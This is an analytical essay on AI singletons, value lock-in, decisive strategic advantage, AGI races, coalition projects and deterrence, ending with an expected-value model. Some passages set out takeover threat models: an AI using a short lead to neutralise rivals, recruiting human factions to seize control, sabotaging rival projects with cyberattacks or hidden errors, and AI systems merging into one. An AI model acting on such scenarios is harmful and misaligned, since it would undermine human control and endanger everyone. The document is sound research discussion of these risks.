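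A ban on certain weapons would restrict people the least. The AI systems enforcing it would only have to recognise obvious violations, so their values would not need to match the founders' exactly. People could still change their laws, leaders and beliefs. A proposal to prevent nuclear war therefore need only make the ban permanent. But a body strong enough to enforce the ban could also make other things permanent, and MacAskill warns that a world which began by committing to a few minimal moral norms could end up with a much more thorough lock-in.

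### Why protection needs some permanence

Even if a ban on a dangerous weapon had only a 1 per cent chance of lapsing each year, it would probably lapse within a century. If anybody could make the weapon from household materials, a single lapse might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Founders who wanted a singleton to have at most a 1 per cent chance of failing within 1,000 years would have to keep the yearly risk to about 0.001 per cent. At that rate, it would have an even chance of lasting about 69,000 years. People who design an institution to be very reliable for a limited time will therefore tend to create one that could last far longer, unless they include a dependable way to end it.

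Finnveden and colleagues point out that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering some stable state, it will probably enter one eventually. For example, if there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that somebody makes bad values permanent, there is a 63 per cent chance that it happens within 1,000 years. A society that wanted to keep its options open would have to reliably prevent such lock-in, which would require stable institutions.

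However, the protection may have to outlast the protector. Successive governments could maintain a ban, or scientists might develop a defence that made it unnecessary. A permanent singleton is needed only if the danger never goes away and no succession of governments could be trusted to contain it.

### How a multipolar world could become stuck

A world with many independent powers could also become fixed. MacAskill suggests that star systems might be so much easier to defend than to attack that their owners could keep them indefinitely, whereas new weapons eventually overcame earlier defences such as castles and trenches. If the rule was "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when space settlement began would control almost all resources from then on, and if governments auctioned the stars, the richest groups would control them instead.

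Star systems could be claimed soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. Owners could later trade or give away their stars, but the final division would still depend heavily on the first one. Borders would stay fixed forever only if defenders had a very strong advantage, not just a moderate one, and nobody knows whether they would.

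Agreements could have a similar effect on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that two countries could build their automated armed forces to obey a treaty, in a way each could verify. The treaty might still bind them even if both came to regret it. The countries would first have to trust the machines, and Assadi doubts that this would be easy.

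A divided world would preserve more variety than a singleton, and groups with different values could still trade. But strong defences would protect bad governments as well as good ones. Vietnam could not have driven out the Khmer Rouge if Cambodia had been impossible to invade. Each tyranny would have some of a singleton's security within its own borders, although its officials and subjects might hear about better places.

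### Why lock-in might be less likely than it seems

Finnveden and colleagues' main claim is only that permanent rule is possible. They allow that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goals they could not later change. They also consider disagreement a larger obstacle than money. The founders would have to agree on what to make permanent, and each faction would know that a loss might be permanent too. If the rules allowed amendments, the disagreement could continue, because control over amendments would bring control over everything else.

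Copying a single ruler would not necessarily remove factions. People want things for themselves, so each copy of Stalin might want to be the one in charge. AI systems designed to care only about a shared goal could avoid this, but that again depends on solving alignment.

Interpretation could also drift without anyone changing the text. MacAskill compares restarting the original AI to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution. But in 1791 the two men disagreed about whether the Constitution allowed a national bank. Madison said it did not, yet as president he signed the charter for a second one in 1816. Because founders can disagree with each other and change their positions, an institution that wanted to consult them would have to choose which founder to ask and from what point in his life.

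New circumstances would make this harder. Suppose a constitution guarantees one vote to every person, and a digital citizen makes a thousand copies of itself. The judges would have to decide whether the copies share one vote or have one each, and the answer could determine who governs. If several restarted judges disagreed, the institution could choose a cautious compromise, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest. But enough such compromises might produce a society very different from the one its founders intended.

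A singleton might also decay. Assadi cites Robin Hanson's observation that organisms, legal systems, software and firms all seem to "rot" as they age. Competitors normally replace a firm that has decayed too far, but a world government would have none. Rot could make a singleton worse at governing without ending its rule. The rot would threaten the regime's survival only if it damaged the systems protecting the regime, such as its army or its procedures for testing AI.

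Other threats are hard to rule out because nobody has faced them before. Finnveden and colleagues are particularly unsure about computer security, since a single attack might do global damage if power is highly centralised. They also consider that all institutions that reflect seriously on morality might eventually reach similar conclusions. In that case, only those that refused to reflect could keep whatever values they started with.

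In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky said lock-in was one of the weakest points in his case for the importance of this century and called his account of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* has since provided a much more detailed argument, but its central mechanism remains untested because nobody has kept a capable AI system's values fixed for even a few decades while it continued to learn.

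These doubts weaken the case that a regime could last a million years much more than the case that it could last a few centuries. *Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post about ways that lock-in could happen, defines lock-in as anything that stays stable for "centuries, millenia, or longer". A regime with a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.23 per cent would have even odds of lasting 300 years. It could keep the risk that low without perfect AI or an end to all new ideas, if it had no foreign rivals and its leaders managed each succession well.

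## How one could form, and the strategies people have proposed

A singleton could form if one actor gained a decisive strategic advantage, if a coalition gained one, or if independent states agreed to unite. Each route has advocates, while other people would rather keep the world multipolar.

### How a lead could become decisive

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* ties the outcome to the speed of the "takeoff", in which machines go from roughly human intelligence to superintelligence. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. The speed depends on two things:

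rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort doubles and recalcitrance halves, the system improves four times as fast.

At first, people supply nearly all the effort to improve an AI. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, describes a "crossover" point after which much of that effort comes from the AI itself. Each improvement then makes the AI better at finding the next one. Bostrom also expects the AI to become easier to improve (falling "recalcitrance"), so he thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he cannot exclude a slow one. KatjaGrace, who wrote the post, calls this one of the book's most controversial arguments and does not think it holds. KatjaGrace adds that before the crossover most of the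 improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader.

Whether a singleton forms depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between competitors. If the leader is six months ahead and the takeoff lasts a week, the leader will have a superintelligence before anyone else has begun, but if the takeoff lasts 20 years, several projects will be partway through it at once. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, a lead of a few months could give a machine enough time to deal with its potential rivals and establish a singleton.

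Many people object that AI will improve too gradually for a single agent to gain control. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disputes this by analogy with historical cases. One reason the objection could fail is that a short lead matters more when everything moves faster. If all research sped up tenfold, a one-year lead would matter as much as a ten-year lead does today. But rivals could also copy the leader more quickly, so the lead might shrink.

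A small project would need an enormous advantage to dominate the world by production alone. Readers of KatjaGrace's post discussed a claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The commenter diegocaleiro thought this requirement too strong, because a project might need to overpower only a few crucial targets, such as armies, and could steal what it did not produce. Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with a modest share of world output. The team's output would be about $10 trillion, or 8 per cent of present world GDP. Christiano also thought that governments were more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than to let it steal theirs. He took more seriously the possibility that AI research would suddenly become far more valuable than everything else, giving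 a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources 90 per cent of them, but he considered this unlikely, particularly if people saw it coming.

JoshuaFox cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas as examples of a few hundred men defeating empires of millions. Others objected that European diseases had helped the Spanish and that large numbers of local rebels had joined them. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too. It might start a war between human factions, advise one of them, and end up in charge. This is a good reply to anyone who imagines an AI fighting all of humanity alone. It also means that the conquests are better evidence of what a small group can achieve in a divided society than of what technology can achieve by itself.

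A country might instead pull ahead through economic growth. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent, roughly the share of China or the United States, to 95 per cent. But that acceleration would have to be considerably larger than Britain's. Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, which would take a country from 15 per cent to only about 76 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would require relative growth of about 108-fold. If the country grew by 30 per cent a year and the rest of the world by 3 per cent, this would take 20 years.

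Other countries would notice long before then, and Assadi accepts that several might accelerate at about the same time. He thinks a nuclear-armed coalition with only 5 per cent of world output could exert considerable leverage over one with 95 per cent. But a country that suddenly learned how to block nuclear missiles might be able to conquer the world without getting any richer. A country could also gain a large lead without accelerating if its rivals stagnated for long enough.

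Whether a lead in AI lasts would depend partly on what the leader did with its discoveries. *Paths to singleton*, an essay comparing ways an AI takeoff could go, contrasts projects that sell their algorithms with projects that keep them secret. Selling them favours a multipolar outcome, because anyone with enough money can catch up. A project that keeps its algorithms secret might still rent out its AI, which a rival could use to build its own. Secrets also leak, and discoveries are often quicker to repeat once somebody has shown that they work. A leader that wanted a singleton might therefore have to give up a lot of revenue and have its AI work on improving itself.

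Finally, a leader might choose not to use its advantage. A commenter called Larks, drawing on Bostrom, suggested that the United States in the 1940s would probably not have gambled on an even chance of world domination or destruction, but that an AI indifferent to risk might. Walker's *Superintelligent takeover* also credits "quintessentially human considerations" with restraining the United States, and imagines a state that could safely disarm every other country without killing anyone. Such a state's leaders would have far less reason to hesitate. However, the United States may not have been able to conquer the Soviet Union anyway, so its restraint is weak evidence of what a more powerful leader would do.

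### Getting there first

If one power will dominate the world, it seems better that it be a decent one. In "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, that China is still in the race, and that the free world's survival is at stake. In 2024 Amodei, who later called for AI developers to slow down, wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". That same year, according to *The Manhattan Trap*, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI.

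The people who advocate this mostly want to protect democracies from authoritarian powers, and do not necessarily want a singleton. But whoever held an advantage that no other country could resist would have the means to create one.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI (Barnett and Scher, 2025), lists seven things an American national project would have to do: stay ahead of other countries, keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, avoid a war, overcome any limits on hardware and software, keep control of its AI, turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent anyone from using the project to seize power. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance of doing each, it would have a 48 per cent chance of doing them all. At 80 per cent each, the chance would be 21 per cent. The chances are not really independent, since a competent government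 might do well at most of the seven. But a project could also succeed at one by doing worse at another, for example by staying ahead at the expense of safety.

The strategy also depends on first place being decisive. If it is, a careful project that comes second may achieve nothing, so giving up some safety for speed could make sense. Otherwise, coming second may only mean losing some customers, and a project that rushed will have taken the risk for little benefit.

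A narrow lead might not be decisive. Suppose an AI's capability doubles every four months because of its own research, and its rivals improve at the same rate. A project with a four-month lead would stay twice as capable as its nearest rival, and one with a year's lead would stay eight times as capable. To pull much further ahead, a project would need to double its capability many times before its rival began to do the same. If each new model took three to six months to train, a leader with a six-month head start could train only one or two generations before its rival started. It might improve the software around the model much faster, but nobody knows how much capability that could add.

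The leader would then have to turn its intelligence into power before the others caught up. Cyberattacks on rival projects would probably be quickest, and could either delete a rival's models or introduce small errors that its engineers would struggle to find. Gaining political influence or earning enough money to buy up the world's computer chips could take years. The leader's success might therefore depend as much on the security of the second-placed project as on its own intelligence.

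Rivals could also unite against the leader, because a project that could defeat any one of them might not be able to defeat five together. But weaker states have usually not all combined against the strongest one, even when they could have, as was often the case. Two or three large blocs seem more likely than a single alliance of everyone else, though this would still prevent a singleton.

Computers secure enough to stop a badly aligned AI from seizing power would also stop a well-aligned one from disabling its dangerous rivals. Someone who feared any singleton might want to keep the AI race close, so that no winner had time to take over, but a close race also encourages competitors to take fewer precautions.

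The belief that a singleton is possible could make people race to create one. *Paths to singleton* describes a world in which a singleton could form only through an extraordinary effort. An actor who foresaw the possibility might make that effort, either to control the singleton or to stop somebody else from controlling it.

### Why a race might defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. It argues that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous for the countries taking part.

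If China believed an American project would soon make its nuclear deterrent useless, it would have a strong reason to stop the project. It could attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war limited. It could also steal the model, which would wipe out much of the American lead. Better security would make theft harder but give China more reason to attack.

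The United States could avoid this danger in three situations, none of which helps the case for racing. China might not realise how important superintelligence was, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to. The United States might hide its progress, but it would be hard to conceal large data centres, their electricity use and the movements of many researchers. Or China might decide not to attack because it thought it could win the race, but the race would then be so close that either side could lose by slowing down for safety.

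Even if the project avoided a war, it might lose control of its AI. An AI that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat its makers. The AI would also have to improve very rapidly to gain such an advantage, which would leave little time to test ways of controlling it. And if its makers did keep control, a few officials or executives could use it against their own country. A project that the United States began to protect democracy could therefore end it at home, especially since the project would have to develop the AI quickly and in secret.

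*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In its example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks the other will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is more than one in nine. Inspections could be far from perfect and still give it that much confidence.

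The numbers are illustrative, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each country would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth more than 10, each would do better to race regardless of what the other did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. A government that trusted its engineers and its own intentions might well value winning that highly. The argument is therefore most persuasive to governments that already take the dangers seriously.

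A second example shows how a government could knowingly risk catastrophe. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if it holds back. If it regards Chinese domination as just as bad as human extinction, it will go ahead. By the same reasoning, it would hold back if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent.

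Inspectors could monitor superintelligence projects more easily than AI in general, because the largest training projects need conspicuous data centres and governments could keep them separate from ordinary commercial and military systems. *The Manhattan Trap* concedes that this would change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to do it with far fewer chips. It also expects the agreement to need little enforcement, since no country would want to break it as long as it trusted the others. That seems optimistic, because even one government that considered the dangers exaggerated would see an opportunity in breaking the agreement, and the rest would have to decide whether to use force.

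### A coalition that becomes a government

A group of countries could develop AGI together instead of racing one another. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first project to succeed became a de facto world government, whether or not anyone had planned it. The note is presented as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, and its recommendations are tentative. It argues only that this possibility strengthens the case for certain arrangements, which other considerations might still outweigh.

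The argument assumes alignment is achievable. The project would have to decide whose instructions its AGI should follow, and the obvious choice would be its own governing board, which could also settle unclear cases and change the rules. The board would then control the AGI and any systems the AGI built. If a large intelligence explosion followed, the project would soon have superintelligence and, unless others quickly stopped it, a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed, prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence, and take control of resources in space. The project could hand power back by publishing its models or giving them to political leaders, but that would be its own decision.

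A single AI project is more likely to become a singleton if AI improves quickly, keeps improving for a long time, and does so without much help from outside the project. Forethought says we do not know whether any of these conditions will hold, but cannot rule them out. The likelihood also depends on who runs the project. A private company would be the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has an army, can monitor it and can take it over. A national government would have no such authority above it, although other countries might threaten war or cut off supplies for making chips unless they got access to the models. A coalition that contained the whole chip supply chain would be harder to threaten.

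Forethought prefers a government-led AGI project to a private one because democratic governments, unlike companies, have experience of exercising political power. An AGI that obeyed a chief executive could make that person a dictator. Even if the company's governance worked as intended, its largest shareholders would hold the power. Forethought also expects that a government would eventually take over a private project anyway, in a hurry and without involving other countries.

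Forethought prefers several governments to one, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian, but it would limit membership to democracies. A worldwide democracy would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, and pushing too hard for it might lead the United States to go ahead alone. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join such a project.

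A more controversial argument concerns how much moral diversity each arrangement would add. Going from one ruler to an electorate of a hundred million would multiply the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from there to everyone alive would multiply it by only about 80. If each tenfold increase adds a similar amount of diversity, the first step adds far more. But this way of counting is questionable. A coalition representing 800 million people would leave out about 90 per cent of humanity, including entire religious and political traditions, and the excluded people might add more diversity than another few hundred million voters from similar countries.

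The founders would also agree to replace the arrangement after a fixed number of years. Forethought thinks it would be very hard to design a good world government in advance, and that people would do better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. Its precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation that governments set up in 1964 under interim rules. The United States began with a majority of the votes and accepted a smaller share when the members agreed on permanent rules. This is encouraging, but giving up influence over a satellite business is a much smaller concession than giving up control of the world.

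Countries in the coalition would have fixed votes that reflected their size. If each person had a vote, a country could gain power by creating vast numbers of digital citizens or by raising children in artificial wombs. If each country had one vote, around a hundred small countries would have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. Fixed votes avoid both problems at first, but Forethought acknowledges that voting power per person could become very unequal. For example, if two members started with equal votes and 100 million people each, and one grew to 10 billion people, each of its citizens would have a hundredth of the influence of a citizen in the other.

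Finally, countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible assurances that nobody would violate their sovereignty. Without these, they might steal the models, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the project. Forethought would still be reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power.

These terms improve on a race by a single country, mainly because they make it harder for one leader to take all the power. But the dangers that *The Manhattan Trap* describes remain, since its argument applies equally to a coalition of democracies. China and Russia would face a rival with more money, chips and soldiers than the United States alone. The coalition's assurances would also be hardest to believe once it had superintelligence, when they mattered most, because outsiders could no longer punish it for breaking them.

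The members would have the same difficulty with one another. A vote on the governing board is useful only if the AGI obeys the board. If most of the data centres were in one country and its engineers had secretly trained the system to obey them, the other members' votes would be worthless. The promise to renegotiate could also fail if members who benefited from the interim rules refused to change them. A coalition could reduce these risks by keeping critical computers in several countries and letting each member inspect the code, but this would slow the coalition down and give spies more opportunities.

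### Federation after a shock

States might also unite voluntarily, without anyone having a decisive lead. People usually expect this to happen after a disaster has made clear how much harm their independence could do. The two world wars were about as strong a shock as humanity has had, and states responded to both by creating global institutions, but they kept the power to defy them.

The League of Nations began work in 1920. The United States never joined, the League had no army, and its Council generally needed unanimity for important decisions. After the League rejected Japan's claims to Manchuria in 1933, Japan left and kept the territory. Economic sanctions did not stop Italy from conquering Ethiopia. The founders of the United Nations gave five great powers a veto partly to keep them as members. None of the five has left, but the organisation cannot force them to obey.

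In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which went much further. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country for violations, and no country could veto a punishment. The United States would give up its atomic bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and objected to a body in which the Americans and their allies could outvote it. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted.

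The authority would have had more control over the great powers than any global body before or since, though it would not have been a full singleton, since states would have kept their taxes and ordinary armies. Conditions were unusually favourable. Atomic bombs had just destroyed two cities, and the only country that had them was offering to give them up. The plan failed anyway, because neither side would make itself vulnerable first and the Soviet Union expected to lose every important vote. China would face much the same difficulty with a coalition of democracies.

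Walker imagines a digital version of the plan, in which a dominant country with a superintelligence persuades the others to give up their own AI, supposedly for global unity. The Soviet Union could refuse the original plan because it was able to build its own bomb within three years. A country facing an established superintelligence might have no such alternative, so its agreement would hardly be voluntary.

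Unification could also be gradual. Assadi notes that very different countries have adopted similar rules on human cloning, and cites Hanson's suggestion that national elites are merging into a global one that might eventually act as a kind of world government. Existing institutions can offer rewards. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, helps countries develop civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds are trying to build weapons, though a country that wants weapons badly enough can do without it.

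A new religion or ideology might unify the world where diplomats have failed. Assadi gives the example of someone in the year 600 wondering whether one state would ever control all of the Middle East and North Africa. That person would probably have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam. The example is a good reason not to rule out unification just because no present institution seems capable of it, but it does not show that unification is likely. An ideology that spread so quickly might also do so partly by conquest.

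Two world wars and one failed plan suggest that fear alone is not enough, though these are few cases and a worse disaster might change more minds. States would also need a sequence of steps in which no state had to disarm before the others, and a voting system that did not leave a great power permanently in the minority.

### Whether several AI powers could stay in balance

Other people would rather prevent any singleton from forming. Once very powerful AI exists, their ability to do so would depend partly on how quickly the leading system could attack, how quickly the other systems could defend themselves, and how far behind the leader they were.

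Suppose two AI systems develop in the same way, but the second starts later by a lag *L*. The first needs a time *A* to prepare an attack that would permanently disable the second, and the second needs a time *D* to prepare a defence that would stop the attack. The attack succeeds if *A* is less than *L* + *D*. If *A* is six months, *D* is three and *L* is two, the defence is ready a month before the attack. If *L* is five months instead, the attack comes two months before the defence is ready. Takeoff takes both systems the same time, so its length matters only if it affects *A*, *D* or *L*.

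Nobody knows these times, so it makes more sense to use probabilities. Suppose the attack time averages six months, the defence time three and the lag two, and each varies independently along a bell curve, with standard deviations of 3, 1.5 and 1 months. The leader then has a 39 per cent chance of being able to disable its rival. If the average lag rises to five months, the chance rises to 72 per cent. If the lag stays at two months but the average defence time falls to two, the chance is 28 per cent. Someone who expected rivals to be months behind and attacks to take only days would put the chance above 90 per cent.

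An AI that could win might still not attack, because it might be unsure whether it was ahead, or expect to lose valuable trade and face retaliation if it failed. More rivals would also make a singleton less likely, because the attacker would have to defeat them all and would be exposed while it tried. Policies that strengthened defence or made failure worse for the attacker would therefore favour a multipolar outcome. However, the model leaves out long wars and partial victories, and treats the attack as a single event, so it is better for comparing policies than for predicting what will happen.

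AI systems might also bargain instead of fighting. *Paths to singleton* describes how a weaker system could surrender in return for the winner adopting some of its goals. If the weaker system had 30 per cent of their combined resources, the stronger one might change itself to spend up to 30 per cent of those resources on the weaker one's goals. Both would avoid the damage of a war, but only one agent would remain. A series of such mergers could end in a singleton without any system being defeated. To prevent conquest, systems might also agree to punish any attacker, or arrange for their hardware to become useless if captured.

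One advantage of having several AI powers is that the outcome doesn't depend on a single attempt. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being well aligned, a single one would probably be bad, but there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten was good. Humans might then be able to side with it, and their support could decide a close conflict. People could also learn from mistakes in earlier systems when building later ones. But these chances would not be independent. If ten companies used similar training methods, one flaw could affect all ten systems. Trying to create more AI powers to balance one another would also make it harder to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. And humanity could suffer terribly in a war between them, even if neither side wanted to harm it.

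### Defence, deterrence and a halt

One way to protect a multipolar world is to develop defensive technology faster than offensive technology. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed this in 2023 as "defensive acceleration". Better computer security is a good place to start. For example, seL4, a small operating-system core, lets each component access only the memory and devices it has explicit permission to use, so an intruder who breaks into one component cannot easily reach the rest. Its designers proved mathematically that it keeps components separate, and it resisted attacks in a test by DARPA, the American military research agency.

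Other tools might make it easier to cooperate without a central authority. AI assistants could look for agreements that benefit everybody, negotiate the terms and check that each side keeps to them. Encryption could let organisations train a shared model without revealing their data to one another. Scientists could combine many specialised AI tools instead of relying on one general system. These tools would address some of the coordination problems that make a singleton attractive, but none could force a great power to cooperate.

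Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against. They discuss it as part of a "light-touch" future, in which private companies keep developing AI with little government intervention. They have not seen a credible account of how that future would remain stable, and they expect governments to step in as AI becomes more important to national security. Their objection applies to relying on defence alone. Better vaccines and safer software would still be useful under almost any other plan, including a singleton.

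Rival governments could also deter one another from building superintelligence. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, each would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to dominance. If the threats were credible, governments might never have to carry them out. Deterrence would require much less trust than a treaty, because each country could protect itself.

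This strategy would work only while governments could see what their rivals were doing and could reach their data centres. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep AI models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to spy on the projects and damage them. Large projects are easy to find at present because they need many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change if developers needed fewer. A government might also misjudge how close a rival was, attack too early and start a war, or discover too late that the rival had hidden its progress. Nuclear deterrence is easier in one respect, because a state responds to an attack that has already happened, whereas here it would have to respond to research.

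Barnett and Scher prefer to build an international "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous AI development whenever governments decide to. They would eventually use it to halt frontier development until researchers could justify going further. They rate the risks of this and three other futures as follows:

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
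|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements by researchers who think that superintelligence would probably kill everyone if anybody built it soon. Someone who thought alignment was easier would rate the national project's risk of losing control much lower, but would still rate its risks of war and lock-in as high, since a successful project could dominate other countries even if its AI worked perfectly. The halt gets the best ratings partly because Barnett and Scher assume that governments manage to agree on one, which they admit would be difficult.

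They also say that a halt is not a complete strategy. It might last for decades while researchers worked on alignment, but governments would then face the same choice between one project and several. They would have had more time to prepare, and the institution that enforced the halt would already have some power over the world's strongest countries.

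## How to weigh survival against lock-in

Even if governments halted AI development, they would eventually have to choose between one supreme power and several. A small model can show the minimum probability of benevolence that would make a singleton worth the risk. The model is illustrative, since nobody has measured any of the quantities in it, but it helps to show which disagreements matter most.

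### The break-even chance of benevolence

If the best possible future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a future worse than extinction has a negative value. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

A multipolar world has some chance *r* of an existential catastrophe, which the model counts as worth nothing. If it avoids one, it is worth *v*:

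value of a multipolar world = (1 − *r*) × *v*

The value *v* is below 1 because rival powers would probably waste resources on conflict and fail to agree on some things they all want. Competition might also lead to the evolutionary future that Assadi describes. Anyone who accepts his lower bound on its probability should allow for it in either *r* or *v*, but not both.

A singleton needs four numbers:

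- *s* is the chance that humanity survives its creation and its rule.
- *b* is the chance that it is benevolent.
- *g* is its value if it is good.
- *m* is its value if it is bad.

value of a singleton = *s* × (*b* × *g* + (1 − *b*) × *m*)

A bad singleton would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense if it permanently wasted most of humanity's potential. In the model, it still has a separate value from extinction, because people's lives under it might be tolerable, or so terrible that extinction would have been better.

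The founders break even when the two values are equal. Dividing both by *s*, subtracting *m* and dividing by *g* − *m* gives the chance of benevolence they need:

*b* = ((1 − *r*) × *v* / *s* − *m*) / (*g* − *m*)

In the three cases below, humanity has a 95 per cent chance of surviving the singleton's creation and then a 95 per cent chance of surviving its rule, so *s* is 0.9025. A good singleton is worth 0.8.

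| Case | *r* | *v* | *m* | Break-even *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous multipolar world | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 45% |
| The same, but a bad singleton is worse than extinction | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 68% |
| Safer and better multipolar world | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | Over 99% |

In the first case, the multipolar world is worth 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. Dividing by 0.9025 gives 0.388, subtracting 0.05 leaves 0.338, and dividing by 0.75 gives 0.45, the minimum probability that the singleton would be benevolent. The founders could accept a singleton that was slightly more likely to be bad than good, because the alternative is so poor. In the third case, they would have to be almost certain that it would be benevolent. If *v* were 0.81 instead of 0.8, even a singleton that was sure to be benevolent would not be worth the risk of creating it.

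Caplan guesses that a single world state would have a 25 per cent chance of becoming lastingly totalitarian, which would limit *b* to 75 per cent. The true figure would be lower, since a singleton could also fail through incompetence or its founders' moral errors. A *b* of 75 per cent would be enough in the first two cases but far too low in the third.

### Which inputs drive the answer

Changing one number at a time in the first case gives these results:

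| Input | Lower value | Break-even *b* | Higher value | Break-even *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* (0.3) | 0.1 | 60% | 0.5 | 30% |
| *v* (0.5) | 0.3 | 24% | 0.8 | 76% |
| *s* (0.9025) | 0.8 | 52% | 1 | 40% |
| *g* (0.8) | 0.6 | 61% | 1 | 36% |
| *m* (0.05) | −0.5 | 68% | 0.2 | 31% |

Over these ranges, the quality of a surviving multipolar world matters at least as much as *r*, the risk that rival powers will destroy everything. Advocates of a singleton usually concentrate on *r*. Two people who agree completely about the danger of engineered pandemics could still disagree about a singleton because only one of them expects free and competing societies to do well if they survive.

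The chance of surviving the singleton's creation, *s*, matters less, unless the founders plan to use force. If a great-power war lowered *s* to 0.5, the break-even chance would rise to 87 per cent.

If the value of a bad singleton is low enough, it can outweigh everything else. At *m* = −5, the founders would need to be 93 per cent confident that the singleton would be benevolent, and the figure approaches 100 per cent as *m* falls further. Someone who fears a sadistic and immortal dictator will reject almost any singleton. But a multipolar world could contain terrible regimes too, which should lower *v*.

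Estimates of *g* and *v* should also rest on the same standard. MacAskill's figures, an 80 per cent chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10 per cent of the best, give the default future an expected value of 0.08. If a good singleton were still worth 0.8, a 5 per cent chance of benevolence would be enough. But someone who expects most surviving futures to miss most of what is valuable has little reason to expect well-meaning founders to find it. If a good singleton were also worth only 0.1, the required chance of benevolence would rise to 77 per cent.

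### The value of waiting

A multipolar world can become a singleton later, but a singleton may never become multipolar again, because it can stop any rival from arising. The comparison so far leaves out this difference, so founders who reach the break-even point today might still do better to wait.

Suppose the founders in the first case wait 20 years, during which the multipolar world has a 0.2 per cent risk of existential catastrophe each year. The world has a 96 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe over that period, so waiting reduces the singleton's expected value by about 4 per cent. A singleton created today, with a 45 per cent chance of benevolence, has an expected value of 0.35. If better institutions or progress on alignment raise that chance to 60 per cent, the later singleton has an expected value of 0.451, or 0.434 after allowing for the risk of waiting, which is 24 per cent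 more than if the founders act at once.

A much smaller improvement in *b*, from 45 to just over 47 per cent, would also justify the wait. Founders who expected to be 60 per cent confident in 20 years should act now only if they were already about 57 per cent confident.

Waiting can help even if the average chance of benevolence stays the same, provided that the founders learn more about that chance. If *b* is really either 75 or 15 per cent, with equal odds, and 20 years of research would show which, the founders could create the singleton in the first case and keep the multipolar world in the second. That plan is worth 0.44, about a quarter more than making either choice today. It works only if the founders are willing to give up the singleton when *b* turns out to be low.

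In this example, waiting would be a mistake in three situations. The first is if the founders would learn nothing and improve nothing, because they would take 20 years of risk for no benefit. The second is if the yearly risk were above about 1.3 per cent, when even a rise in *b* to 60 per cent would not be worth the wait. The third is if there were more than about a 21 per cent chance that a rival would impose a bad singleton during the 20 years. But rivals who reasoned this way about each other would all hurry, and a hurried singleton would probably be less likely to be benevolent.

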